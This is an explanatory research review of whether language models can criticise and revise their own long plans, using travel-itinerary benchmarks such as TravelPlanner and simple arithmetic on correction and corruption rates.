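# Can language models critique and refine their own long plans? The evidence on self-feedback loops

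## What a self-feedback loop is and how a plan is judged

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text a user gives it. If a user asks for a three-day itinerary, the model will write one, but the plan will often contain a mistake, such as a hotel that doesn't allow short stays or a total that exceeds the budget. A self-feedback loop is meant to remove such mistakes using the model alone. The model writes a plan, criticises it, and rewrites it in response to the criticism, for as many rounds as the designer allows. Whether this works depends on whether the model can find and fix its own errors by rereading the plan.

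A plan, such as a travel itinerary, is a sequence of steps or bookings that must together satisfy several constraints, which are conditions such as a budget. Automated planning is the field that computes sequences of actions for robots and other machines. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) defines a plan in this field as a sequence of actions that reaches a goal from a given starting state. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action can happen. For example, a robot arm cannot lift a block while another block sits on top of it.

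### The loop, step by step

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop down as a short algorithm, and later versions mostly keep its shape:

1. The model receives the task and writes a first plan.
2. A second call to the same model receives the task and the plan, and returns feedback.
3. If the feedback contains a signal to stop, or the rounds have run out, the loop ends and returns the latest plan.
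4. Otherwise another call receives the task with all earlier plans and feedback, writes a new plan, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The call in step 2 is the critic and the call in step 4 is the reviser. One model can do both, because only the prompt (the instruction text) changes. Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, gave their critic eight constraints on itineraries, with a description of each, and asked it to mark each one as success or fail. The reviser's prompt in *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) is simpler: "revise the plan according to feedback from Critics".

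The number of rounds is a design choice. Madaan and colleagues allowed four rounds, and Valmeekam and colleagues allowed fifteen. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), which runs the 2023 loop as a baseline, allows up to ten. When the rounds run out, the loop returns its last plan, even if an earlier one was better.

The critic does two jobs. It gives a yes-or-no verdict, which determines whether the loop stops, and it writes an explanation, which guides the reviser. A critic can give the right verdict with a wrong explanation. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) treats the two jobs separately.

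### A worked example

Suppose someone in Vienna wants three days in Salzburg and sets four constraints: the trip must cost no more than €400, the stay must respect the hotel's minimum number of nights, no restaurant may appear twice, and there must be no flights. The model writes this invented itinerary:

| Day | Bookings | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Train to Salzburg €45; dinner at the Adler €25; Hotel Linden €110 | €180 |
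| 2 | Fortress €15; dinner at the Krone €30; Hotel Linden €110 | €155 |
| 3 | Museum €15; lunch at Café Dom €20; train home €45 | €80 |

The traveller stays two nights at Hotel Linden, which meets the hotel's minimum. The restaurants differ, and the transport is by rail. But the bookings add up to €415, which is over budget. No single line looks wrong, so the critic can find the fault only by adding up all the prices.

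An accurate critique would point out that the trip is €15 over budget and suggest a cheaper room. Suppose there are two on the hotel list: Guesthouse Auer, at €95 a night with no minimum stay, and the Brunner Inn, at €80 a night with a three-night minimum. If the reviser picks the Auer, the total falls to €385 and the plan is valid. If it picks the Brunner, the total falls to €355 but the plan violates the minimum stay. An accurate critique can therefore still lead to an invalid plan, because a change that satisfies one constraint may violate another.

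Now suppose the critic misses the fault and approves the €415 plan. The loop stops, the reviser never runs, and the traveller gets an itinerary she cannot afford. Approving an invalid plan is a false acceptance, which many papers, including Valmeekam and colleagues', call a false positive.

The critic may also report a fault that doesn't exist. If it wrongly says the €415 plan repeats a restaurant, the reviser might swap Café Dom for another €20 lunch, which wastes a round and leaves the plan over budget. The damage is worse when the plan was already valid, as the €385 version was. If the critic wrongly says that Guesthouse Auer requires three nights, the reviser moves the traveller to a hotel at €125 a night, and the total rises to €445, which is over budget. Faulting a valid plan is a false rejection, which many papers call a false negative.

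In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo as critics of itineraries. The models failed to locate the violation in faulty plans or added baseless criticisms, and their criticisms of valid plans led to needless changes that could spoil the plan.

The critic's two types of error are best measured separately. The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid plans that the critic passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of valid plans that it faults. A critic that approved every plan would make no false rejections, but its loop would always return the first draft. If the critic rejected every plan instead, it would make no false acceptances and would score well on overall accuracy in a test where most plans were invalid, yet the loop would keep rewriting good plans until the rounds ran out.

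Two separate rates measure the reviser's performance. The wrong-to-right rate is the share of wrong plans that revision corrects, and the right-to-wrong rate is the share of right plans that it makes wrong. A loop helps only when revision corrects more plans than it makes wrong.

### Where the feedback comes from

A sound verifier avoids these errors. It is a program that accepts a plan only if it is valid and rejects it only if it is not. For formal planning problems, Valmeekam and colleagues used a verifier named VAL, which checks a plan against the formal rules of the domain. Stechly and colleagues needed only a few lines of code for graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. Their program checks each connection for two points of the same colour. A program could also check the Salzburg trip if someone had written the four constraints and the hotel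 data in a form it could read. A program that only added up the prices would wrongly accept the Brunner Inn.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose building planners around such outside critics, with the language model supplying candidate plans. The critics guarantee that bad plans are kept out, but the planner finds a good plan only if the model eventually proposes one, a limit that *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) also states.

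Oracle feedback is computed by an experimenter from the rules that score the benchmark. Chen and colleagues took theirs from the scoring code of their travel benchmark. Oracle feedback is meant to show what perfect criticism would achieve, so a gain from it is an upper limit on what criticism could add and is little evidence of how well the model criticizes plans. Even a yes or no from an oracle changes the experiment a great deal, because the loop stops as soon as a plan is right, before the reviser can make it wrong.

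Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, gave the name intrinsic self-correction to a loop in which a model corrects itself with no help from a program, answer key, human or other model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) still uses this definition, studying one model that generates, critiques and revises without tools, correct answers or human feedback. It cautions that gains from outside feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

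Outside help can also enter more subtly, through the feedback prompt. Suppose the first prompt for the Salzburg trip leaves out the budget and the critic's prompt includes it. The second draft will probably be cheaper, but only because the model received an instruction it lacked the first time. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, therefore say that a fair test should start from the best first answer the model can give with the same information. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* similarly keeps task-specific hints out of its feedback prompts, because such hints can inflate the results.

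### Why long plans are a hard case

The €415 itinerary meets three of its four constraints, so it scores 75% if each constraint is graded separately. It scores zero if the plan is graded as a whole, because a traveller with €400 cannot book it.

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of travel requests, reports both a micro and a macro pass rate. The micro pass rate is the share of applicable constraints met across all plans. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint of a given type. The benchmark computes each rate separately for unstated commonsense constraints, such as not repeating restaurants, and for hard constraints that the user states, such as the budget. The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint of both types. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still uses the same measures.

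The scores can differ widely. In a 2024 test on 180 requests, GPT-4-Turbo was given all the necessary information in its prompt. Its plans met 80.4% of the commonsense constraints, but only 17.2% of the plans met all eight, and 4.4% met all eight and every hard constraint.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a plan had an independent 80.4% chance of meeting each of eight constraints, it would meet them all 17.5% of the time (0.804 to the eighth power). The observed rate was 17.2%, but the close match is partly luck, since the real rates were far from equal. On the 1,000 test requests, GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction, yet it respected the minimum stay in only 28.8% to 37.4% of plans, depending on the difficulty of the request. Xie and colleagues note that the minimum stay and the budget are global constraints, which depend on choices spread over the whole trip. Assuming independence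 again, a plan with a 90% chance of meeting each constraint would pass 66% of the time with four constraints and 12% of the time with twenty.

Length makes the critic's job harder too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the reference material alone averaged about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) before they filtered it. One baseless complaint is enough to reject a good plan, so a critic that judged each of eight constraints correctly 95% of the time, again independently, would wrongly reject about a third of valid plans.

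The 4.4% figure is now dated. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) tested two newer models on 50 requests from an adapted version of the benchmark. The system had to work out which requirements applied and then produce a plan. It identified all the requirements in 84% of requests with Qwen3-4B and 86% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its final plans passed in 16% of requests with Qwen3-4B and 90% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So a model can help list the constraints correctly and still write plans that break them. These pass rates don't measure self-feedback, because the benchmark's own checks supplied the feedback, and they can't be compared directly with the 2024 result because the protocol changed.

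### Why researchers wanted the loop to work

Human checking is slow and costs money. Xie and colleagues paid 20 graduate students to write reference plans at about 12 minutes each, or roughly 245 hours for 1,225 plans. Madaan and colleagues offered their loop as a way to avoid such time and expense, since it needs no extra training and no human annotation beyond a few examples in the prompt. The loop might also make oversight easier, because people would have less output to check if a model could reliably catch its own errors. In a 2022 experiment, Bai and colleagues prompted a model to revise its own harmful answers, which Kamoi and colleagues' survey counts as an intrinsic method.

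In early work on self-feedback, Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Shinn and colleagues reported gains in 2023 with a related method, Reflexion. That same year, Huang and colleagues found that the improvements in Reflexion and another method came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop, and disappeared without them. They also asked why a model able to correct an answer would not give the right one in the first place. The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models. They think a model retrieves something close to text from its training data. If so, a problem being easy to check is no reason to expect the model to check it well.

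## What theory predicts about a model that checks its own plans

Complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, makes the sudoku comparison precise. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a method that solves the hardest problems in NP quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Graph colouring is one of these problems. With three colours and 30 points there are about 200 trillion possible colourings, but checking that no two connected points in a colouring share a colour means looking at 435 connections at most.

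Plans are also easier to check than to find. A program can check a plan by running through its actions once, so the work grows only in proportion to the plan's length. The number of possible plans grows much faster, and ten options at each of 20 steps give 10<sup>20</sup> sequences. Stechly and colleagues attribute much of the early optimism about self-feedback to this difference.

They reply that complexity measures the steps of an algorithm that actually carries out the check. A model that only retrieves text close to its training data, as Kambhampati and colleagues suspect, doesn't carry out those steps. Its success at checking would then depend on how many similar checks the training data contained. Even if the model doesn't rely on retrieval, the optimistic argument is limited because complexity theory describes how work grows as problems get large and implies little about one three-day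 trip to Salzburg. A quick check can also be wrong, since one mistake in adding up the prices can give the wrong verdict.

The two views make different predictions when a problem keeps its structure and only the words change. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules under unrelated names, such as an action called "succumb" that requires a fact called "pain". A program needs the same number of steps to check a plan in either version, yet in 2024 GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of valid plans in Blocksworld and 97% in Mystery Blocksworld. Complexity therefore predicted GPT-4's checking errors poorly. The result doesn't establish that GPT-4 relied on retrieval, though, because a model that reasons but relies on familiar words would show the same pattern.

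### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the question into a measurement. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model score every answer, discarded the low-scoring ones, and compared the accuracy of the remaining answers with the accuracy of all 128. The difference is the generation-verification gap. If J(f) is the average quality of model f's answers and f[w] stands for the same answers reweighted by the critic's scores, then

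gap = J(f[w]) − J(f)

A positive gap means the critic is more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so the paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible.

The gap measures whether a model can pick out its better drafts. A model could be good at this and still be unable to repair a draft it has rejected. The gap also depends on the drafts being different, because a critic can't select a better plan if the model writes the same one every time.

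Song and colleagues then tested the argument that checking is easier than solving on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2 72B, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), solved 8.8% of them on average. Its gap was 17 points, so about 26% of the answers it kept were right. The three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps within 0.1 points of zero. Yet most models in the study showed a gap on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where checking an answer takes nearly as much work as finding it. Song and colleagues suspect that training data contain plenty of checked arithmetic and little checked sudoku, which would fit the retrieval view. The 72B result supports the optimists, because the model gained a great deal once it could check a grid at all. On trivia questions, where checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it, the gap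 stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model.

A stronger critic widened the gap when the writer was held fixed, but a stronger writer with the same critic narrowed it, because the remaining errors were harder to detect. In a self-feedback loop, a larger model is stronger in both roles, so the net effect isn't obvious in advance. In the 2024 experiments, the relative gap rose steadily with training compute, at least when the model reasoned before scoring, but the absolute gap did not.

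Nobody seems to have repeated the sudoku test on a leading 2026 model. The nearest later evidence comes from *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which also found a threshold. A one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model often spoiled correct solutions, while models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with correct answers. A four-billion-parameter model learned from its own feedback to do better at two- and three-person versions of Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying. It could not learn the version with six to eight people this way because the problems were longer, and length is also the obstacle for itineraries.

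### Where an improvement could come from

A model that criticises its own plan gains no new facts about hotels or budgets, so any improvement has to come from knowledge it already had and failed to use. Huang and colleagues asked why such a model would not give the right answer at once. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) offers a partial answer. It argues that a system cannot conclude that its output is wrong if it judges the output with the same signal that selected it, because that signal is by definition strongest for the selected output. The paper reports evidence of a second internal signal, separate from the probabilities the model gives to words, that predicts which errors the model can correct.

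Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a more general account. They define coherence as the joint probability a model assigns to its answers across many questions. A procedure can raise coherence by repeatedly picking one question and answering it again given all the other answers. They prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy, within a certain family of methods, when the model's expectations from training closely match the process that produced the true answers. The theorem assumes that a few correct answers are available. When there are none, the result rests partly on a conjecture. If the account is right, a model that has learned a wrong rule about hotel bookings could make its plans more consistent with one another without making them more valid.

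Other theoretical work predicts a limit to self-improvement. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions as what drives improvement, and derives that improvement levels off exponentially towards a limit. Outside data can raise the limit by making the verifier better. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that the verifier's accuracy bounds the total improvement. The measurements of Song and colleagues are consistent with such a limit. When Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters trained repeatedly on the answers they had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

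*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) finds that a model that only imitates its own output does not change on average. External corrections, tools or formal constraints change that analysis. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes from several such results that a closed system can refine itself, but only within bounds.

Most of this work is about retraining a model on its own output. A self-feedback loop instead rewrites one plan without changing the model, and its limits can be derived with simpler arithmetic.

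### When revision raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of plans that are valid before a round of revision, *u* the wrong-to-right rate and *d* the right-to-wrong rate. A share 1 − *d* of the valid plans stay valid, and a share *u* of the invalid plans become valid. The accuracy after the round is therefore

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)u

Let a be the share of answers that are correct before revision, u the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and d the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. A round of revision adds (1 − a)u to accuracy and removes ad, so it helps only if (1 − a)u exceeds ad. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this relationship holds exactly for any set of answers counted before and after a revision.

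Revision raises accuracy only if *u*, the share of wrong answers it repairs, exceeds *d*, the share of right answers it spoils, multiplied by a/(1 − a), where *a* is the share of first answers that are right. Reitich points out that this multiplier grows quickly, from 3 when 75% of first answers are right to 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a reviser that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. A better planner therefore needs a reviser that spoils far fewer right answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Current models still both repair and spoil answers. In *SIRIS* (2026), a test of whether models can tell when a simulator's errors matter, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and spoiled 10, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and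 spoiled 15.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 plans, of which 350 are valid, and that a round of revision repairs an invalid plan with probability *u* = 0.196 and spoils a valid one with probability *d* = 0.379. One round then repairs about 127 of the 650 invalid plans and spoils about 133 of the 350 valid ones. Accuracy falls only from 35% to 34.5%, even though revision has changed the status of 260 plans, because the repairs and the damage nearly cancel out.

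If the rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy settles where gains and losses cancel. Setting ad equal to (1 − a)u gives

a = u/(u + d)

which is 0.196/0.575 here, or about 34%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, both derive this limit. Each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − u − d, or 0.425 in this case. The starting accuracy drops out. With these rates, a model that began at 10% would rise to 24% after one round, one that began at 80% would fall to 54%, and after five rounds both would be within a point of 34%. Even then the plans themselves don't settle, because each round still spoils about 13% of all plans and repairs as many others.

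Oracle feedback that stops the loop at the first valid plan sets *d* to zero. Accuracy after *n* rounds is then 1 − (1 − u)<sup>n</sup>(1 − a), so the same model's accuracy rises from 35% to 78% in five rounds without the model getting better at repairing plans.

Yang and colleagues tested how well constant rates describe real models. They measured the rates over one round and used them to predict accuracy over five, for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on eight datasets. The predicted curves followed the real ones closely. However, their procedure asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer, whereas the loop of Madaan and colleagues passes along all earlier drafts and feedback. None of the datasets consisted of long plans.

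The rates also seem to depend on the problem. Reitich gave Mistral, an open-weight model, arithmetic problems with solutions by Llama 3.2, another open-weight model, and found that the two rates varied with how deeply the calculations were nested. A single pair of rates predicted overall accuracy to within a point on the original mix of problems, but was off by 7 points on average when all the test problems had the same depth. Using separate rates for each depth reduced the average error to about 4 points. In a planning loop, *u* probably falls over time, because the easy repairs come first and the harder plans remain. If *d* were zero and the rates were constant, every plan would eventually become valid, but in Stechly and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 with a sound verifier still fell short of 100% after 15 rounds.

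### How much a critic's approval is worth

The traveller with an approved itinerary needs a different number, the chance that an approved plan is valid. Let *p* be the share of valid plans among those the critic sees, *t* the share of valid plans it accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate. Valid, accepted plans make up pt of the total and invalid, accepted ones make up (1 − p)f. The valid share of the accepted plans is

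pt/(pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a critic accepts 90% of valid plans and 20% of invalid ones. If 35% of 1,000 plans are valid, it accepts 315 valid plans and 130 invalid ones, so 71% of its approvals are correct. At GPT-4-Turbo's 2024 final pass rate of 4.4%, the same critic would accept about 40 valid plans and 191 invalid ones, and only 17% of its approvals would be correct. To raise that share to 90% without rejecting more valid plans, the critic would have to accept fewer than one in every 200 invalid plans.

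Approval multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by *t*/*f*, which is 4.5 here, so it is informative only if *t* is larger than *f*. For a critic that only passes or fails the plans for one request, the generation-verification gap is the share above minus *p*.

If the loop drew a fresh plan after each rejection, with the same chance of being valid every time, extra rounds would produce more approvals, but still only 17% of the approved plans would be valid. Revision can do better only if the criticism makes the next plan more likely to be valid than a fresh one would be.

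### The effect of length

The longer a plan is, the more likely a critic is to raise a false alarm somewhere in it. If the critic has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of *k* constraints, it will fault 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup> of valid plans, which is 34% at eight constraints and 49% at thirteen.

The critic accepts a faulty plan only if it misses every violation, so the faulty plans most likely to be accepted are those with a single violation, like the €415 trip to Salzburg. The table shows results for a hypothetical writer that meets each constraint 90% of the time and a critic that wrongly flags 5% of met constraints and misses 30% of violated ones.

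| Constraints | First drafts that are valid | Valid plans wrongly faulted | Approved drafts that are valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 66% | 19% | 87% |
| 8 | 43% | 34% | 76% |
| 13 | 25% | 49% | 64% |
| 20 | 12% | 64% | 50% |

The critic's skill on a single constraint is the same in every row. With twenty constraints, 12% of all itineraries are valid, compared with half of those the critic approves, but the critic also rejects nearly two-thirds of the valid ones.

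### What happens when errors are correlated

These figures come from multiplying probabilities, which assumes that the judgements are independent. Real errors tend to share causes, and how this changes the figures depends on which errors occur together.

A critic wrongly faults fewer valid plans when its false alarms overlap. If it misreads the travel dates, for example, it may wrongly fault the hotel, the restaurants and the train in the same plan, and leave other plans alone. With thirteen constraints and a 5% false alarm rate on each, the share of valid plans wrongly faulted could range from 5%, if the false alarms always coincided, to 65%, if they never did. It would be 49% if the false alarms were independent, and a real critic's share is probably lower than that because shared misreadings are common.

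Errors that the writer and the critic share are much more harmful. A model that misunderstands a minimum-stay rule when it writes a plan will probably misunderstand it again when it checks, and so miss the violation. If this raises the miss rate in the table from 30% to 80%, the valid share of approved drafts with thirteen constraints falls from 64% to 31%, compared with 25% without a critic. Measuring the miss rate on planted errors or on another model's plans can therefore make a self-feedback loop look better than it is. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes a related problem in which models reliably fix errors attributed to someone else but fail to fix identical ones in their own output.

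Running the critic several times is a natural remedy. If three critiques were independent and any one of them could reject a plan, the miss rate on a violated constraint would fall from 30% to 2.7%, though false alarms would rise from 5% to 14% per constraint. If the critiques always repeated the same mistakes, neither rate would change. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues call wrong answers that a model repeats across separate samples "self-consistent errors". They found that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, but self-consistent errors do not, so asking again may expose a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

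## Experiments on travel itineraries

Much of the evidence on how well models criticise itineraries comes from one experiment, which Chen and colleagues ran in 2024 on the TravelPlanner benchmark. They measured quantities used in the arithmetic above, such as how many plans a revision improves and how many it makes worse. The models they tested are now old. Later benchmarks show that newer models write much better itineraries, but provide little evidence on how well these models judge itineraries.

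### The TravelPlanner benchmark

Xie and colleagues assembled 1,225 travel requests and a closed database of nearly four million records, so that every model plans from the same flights, hotels and prices. In one request, three people leaving Sacramento want to visit two cities in Washington state over five days for at most $3,600. They need entire rooms, don't want to fly, and hope to eat American, Mediterranean, Italian and French food.

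Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. An easy request has one traveller and a budget. A medium request has two to eight travellers and adds one constraint on food or rooms. A hard request has three constraints, which can also cover transport. Every plan must also follow eight commonsense rules that are not in the request.

The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo met each constraint on the 1,000 test requests in 2024, when its prompt included all the necessary information. The ranges show how these rates varied across difficulty levels.

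| Constraint | What the plan must do | Plans that met it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Commonsense* | | |
| Within sandbox | Use only entries from the database | 71.5–79.3% |
| Complete information | Leave out nothing essential, such as a night's lodging | 94.5–96.4% |
| Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city | 80.8–89.1% |
| Reasonable route | Change cities in a sensible order | 99.1–99.7% |
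| Diverse restaurants | Repeat no restaurant | 87.8–91.1% |
| Diverse attractions | Repeat no attraction | 100% |
| Consistent transport | Avoid conflicts, such as combining flights with one's own car | 56.5–87.5% |
| Minimum stay | Respect each lodging's minimum number of nights | 28.8–37.4% |
| *Hard* | | |
| Budget | Stay within the total | 25.1–37.4% |
| Room rule | Allow pets, smoking, parties, visitors or children as requested | 31.5–43.6% |
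| Room type | Book an entire, private or shared room as requested | 45.7–56.7% |
| Cuisine | Include the requested cuisines | 46.7–57.5% |
| Transport preference | Avoid flights or driving as requested | 77.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo did worst on constraints that require adding up costs or looking up a lodging's rules, and a critic needs the same skills to catch violations of them. The budgets are also tight because Xie and colleagues recalculated each one from the cost of a human-written plan. This guarantees at least one solution but rules out many other plans.

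GPT-4-Turbo converts the written plan into structured fields, and a program then scores them. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TREK*, a newer travel benchmark, that the score therefore depends partly on a model.

GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate was 4.4% overall, 8.0% on easy requests and 2.2% on hard ones. When it had to find the information itself with six search tools, its pass rate was 0.6%. A simple program that picked options by cost met every hard constraint in 31.8% of its plans, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo, but none of the program's plans met all the commonsense constraints.

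Xie and colleagues also saw models ignore accurate feedback from the database. Agents repeated searches after an error message or an empty result, and some kept entering the wrong dates until they gave up.

### Four sources of feedback

Chen and colleagues, who worked at LG Electronics, used the benchmark's 180 validation requests. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the first plans from trimmed reference material, with two example plans in its prompt, and 13 of them (7.2%) were valid. GPT-4-Turbo then revised the plans over four rounds. The feedback came from one of four sources:

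- an oracle, which applied the benchmark's own scoring rules;
- GPT-4-Turbo;
- GPT-3.5-Turbo;
- random content in the correct format.

The feedback covered only the eight commonsense constraints and gave a reason for each failure. In one example, the reason was that a Denver lodging named "Harlem cozy nights" broke the minimum-nights rule, and the reviser then had to find a replacement in the reference material. The reviser rewrote a plan only if the feedback marked at least one constraint as failed.

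These were the final pass rates, which count both commonsense and hard constraints:

| Source of feedback | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 7.2% | 11.7% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.2% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Random | 7.2% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

Only the oracle's feedback produced a lasting gain. In the first round, it improved 46.1% of plans and worsened 1.1%. GPT-4-Turbo's feedback improved 34.4% and worsened 25.0%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback improved 22.2% and worsened 25.0%, almost the same as random feedback, which improved 21.7% and worsened 25.0%. In later rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's feedback improved 18% to 20% of plans and worsened 14% to 22%, so the changes largely cancelled out.

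Chen and colleagues attribute this to the critics' missed violations and baseless complaints.

The reviser's prompt also spelled out some of the unstated rules, such as not repeating restaurants and checking minimum stays. Kamoi and colleagues warn that extra instructions like these can produce a gain by themselves. The instructions are unlikely to explain the oracle's gain, because the reviser also had them in the random condition, where the pass rate hardly changed.

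### Counting the plans

With GPT-4-Turbo's feedback, the number of valid plans out of 180 rose from 13 to 17 after one round, then fell to 13, 13 and 12 over the next three. If each plan had an independent 7.2% chance of being valid, the count would typically vary by three or four between runs. The final pass rates therefore don't establish that GPT-4-Turbo's criticism helped in the first round or did harm by the fourth. Every rate in the table also corresponds to a whole number of plans, which suggests a single run per condition, although the paper's appendix describes averaging five runs.

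A better measure is the number of plans that met all eight commonsense constraints, because the feedback covered only those:

| Source of feedback | Start | After round 1 | After round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 58 | 92 | 107 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 58 | 59 | 51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58 | 44 | 48 |
| Random | 58 | 56 | 55 |

After four rounds, the oracle and GPT-4-Turbo differ by 56 plans, far more than chance would explain. Neither model's criticism did better than random text on the same measure. These counts support the paper's conclusion better than the final pass rates do.

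GPT-4-Turbo's criticism did contain some useful information. After one round, the share of individual commonsense constraints met rose from 82.6% to 86.9%, compared with 82.3% with random feedback and 89.7% with the oracle. GPT-4-Turbo's feedback achieved about 60% of the oracle's gain on individual constraints, but it increased the number of fully compliant plans by only one, compared with 34 for the oracle. Its criticism probably helped fix some violations in plans that still had others, while its baseless complaints caused revisions that introduced violations into plans that had none.

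The oracle's advantage came partly from stopping at the right time, since plans that already met the eight constraints never went to the reviser. Chen and colleagues didn't test an oracle that gave only a pass or fail, which would have separated the effect of stopping from that of the explanations. The explanations probably helped too, because 83 of the 122 plans that went to the reviser in the first oracle round improved, whereas random feedback improved only 39 plans in all.

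### Why accurate feedback repaired so few plans

After four rounds of oracle feedback, 155 of the 180 plans still failed. Some of these failures came from the revision step, since 73 plans broke at least one commonsense constraint even though the reviser had received accurate feedback in every round.

Most of the repairs came in the first round, when GPT-4-Turbo brought 34 of 122 faulty plans into line with all eight constraints, a wrong-to-right rate of 28%. The next three rounds repaired 6 of 88, 3 of 82 and 6 of 79 (4% to 8%), which fits the expectation that easy repairs come first. In the second round, the reviser worsened 26 plans and improved only 16. Every complaint it received was correct, so a better critic would not have solved this problem.

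The other failures involved constraints that the feedback didn't cover. Under TravelPlanner's scoring rules, a plan gets no feedback on its budget or other hard constraints until it satisfies all the commonsense ones, and Chen and colleagues gave only commonsense feedback throughout. At the start, 13 of the 58 plans that met the commonsense constraints (22%) also met the hard ones. After four oracle rounds, 25 of 107 did (23%). The reviser produced many more plans that met the commonsense constraints, but most of them still broke the budget or another hard constraint. Perfect criticism would also have covered the budget, so the 13.9% pass rate is not the limit of what it could achieve, even with the same reviser.

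### How close the experiment came to self-feedback

None of the four conditions was a strict self-feedback loop, in which one model fills every role. When GPT-3.5-Turbo critiqued its own plans, GPT-4-Turbo revised them. When GPT-4-Turbo was the critic, it judged plans written by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

A critic is more likely to miss a writer's errors if it shares the writer's misunderstandings, so GPT-4-Turbo might have criticised its own plans less accurately than it criticised GPT-3.5-Turbo's. But its own first drafts would probably have been better. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

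TravelPlanner's data may also have made the critics look worse than they were, because its lodgings often have names that don't fit their cities. For example, a plan for San Francisco that the benchmark counts as valid includes a room advertised as being in downtown Brooklyn. A critic that knows where Brooklyn is might flag the room as being in the wrong city, and the benchmark would count this as a mistake.

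Chen and colleagues put two worked examples in the critic's prompt, drawn at random from the training set. The 45 human-written plans in that set are all valid, so if the examples came from those plans, neither one showed a correct report of a fault.

The largest gap in the results is that Chen and colleagues describe the critics' missed violations and baseless complaints but give no false acceptance or false rejection rates. Without those rates, it's unclear which kind of error did more damage, and whether a second critique should be able to reject a plan alone or only if the first critique also rejects it.

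### Other attempts at self-feedback on itineraries

Xie and colleagues had already tried Reflexion, in which a model writes comments on its failed attempts and uses them in the next one. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and all the necessary information in the prompt, Reflexion passed 0.6% of test requests, the same as a single direct answer. It also delivered no plan for about 8% of requests, while the direct method always delivered one.

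In the failures examined, the models' critiques often correctly identified a need to save money, but the next plans still included expensive options.

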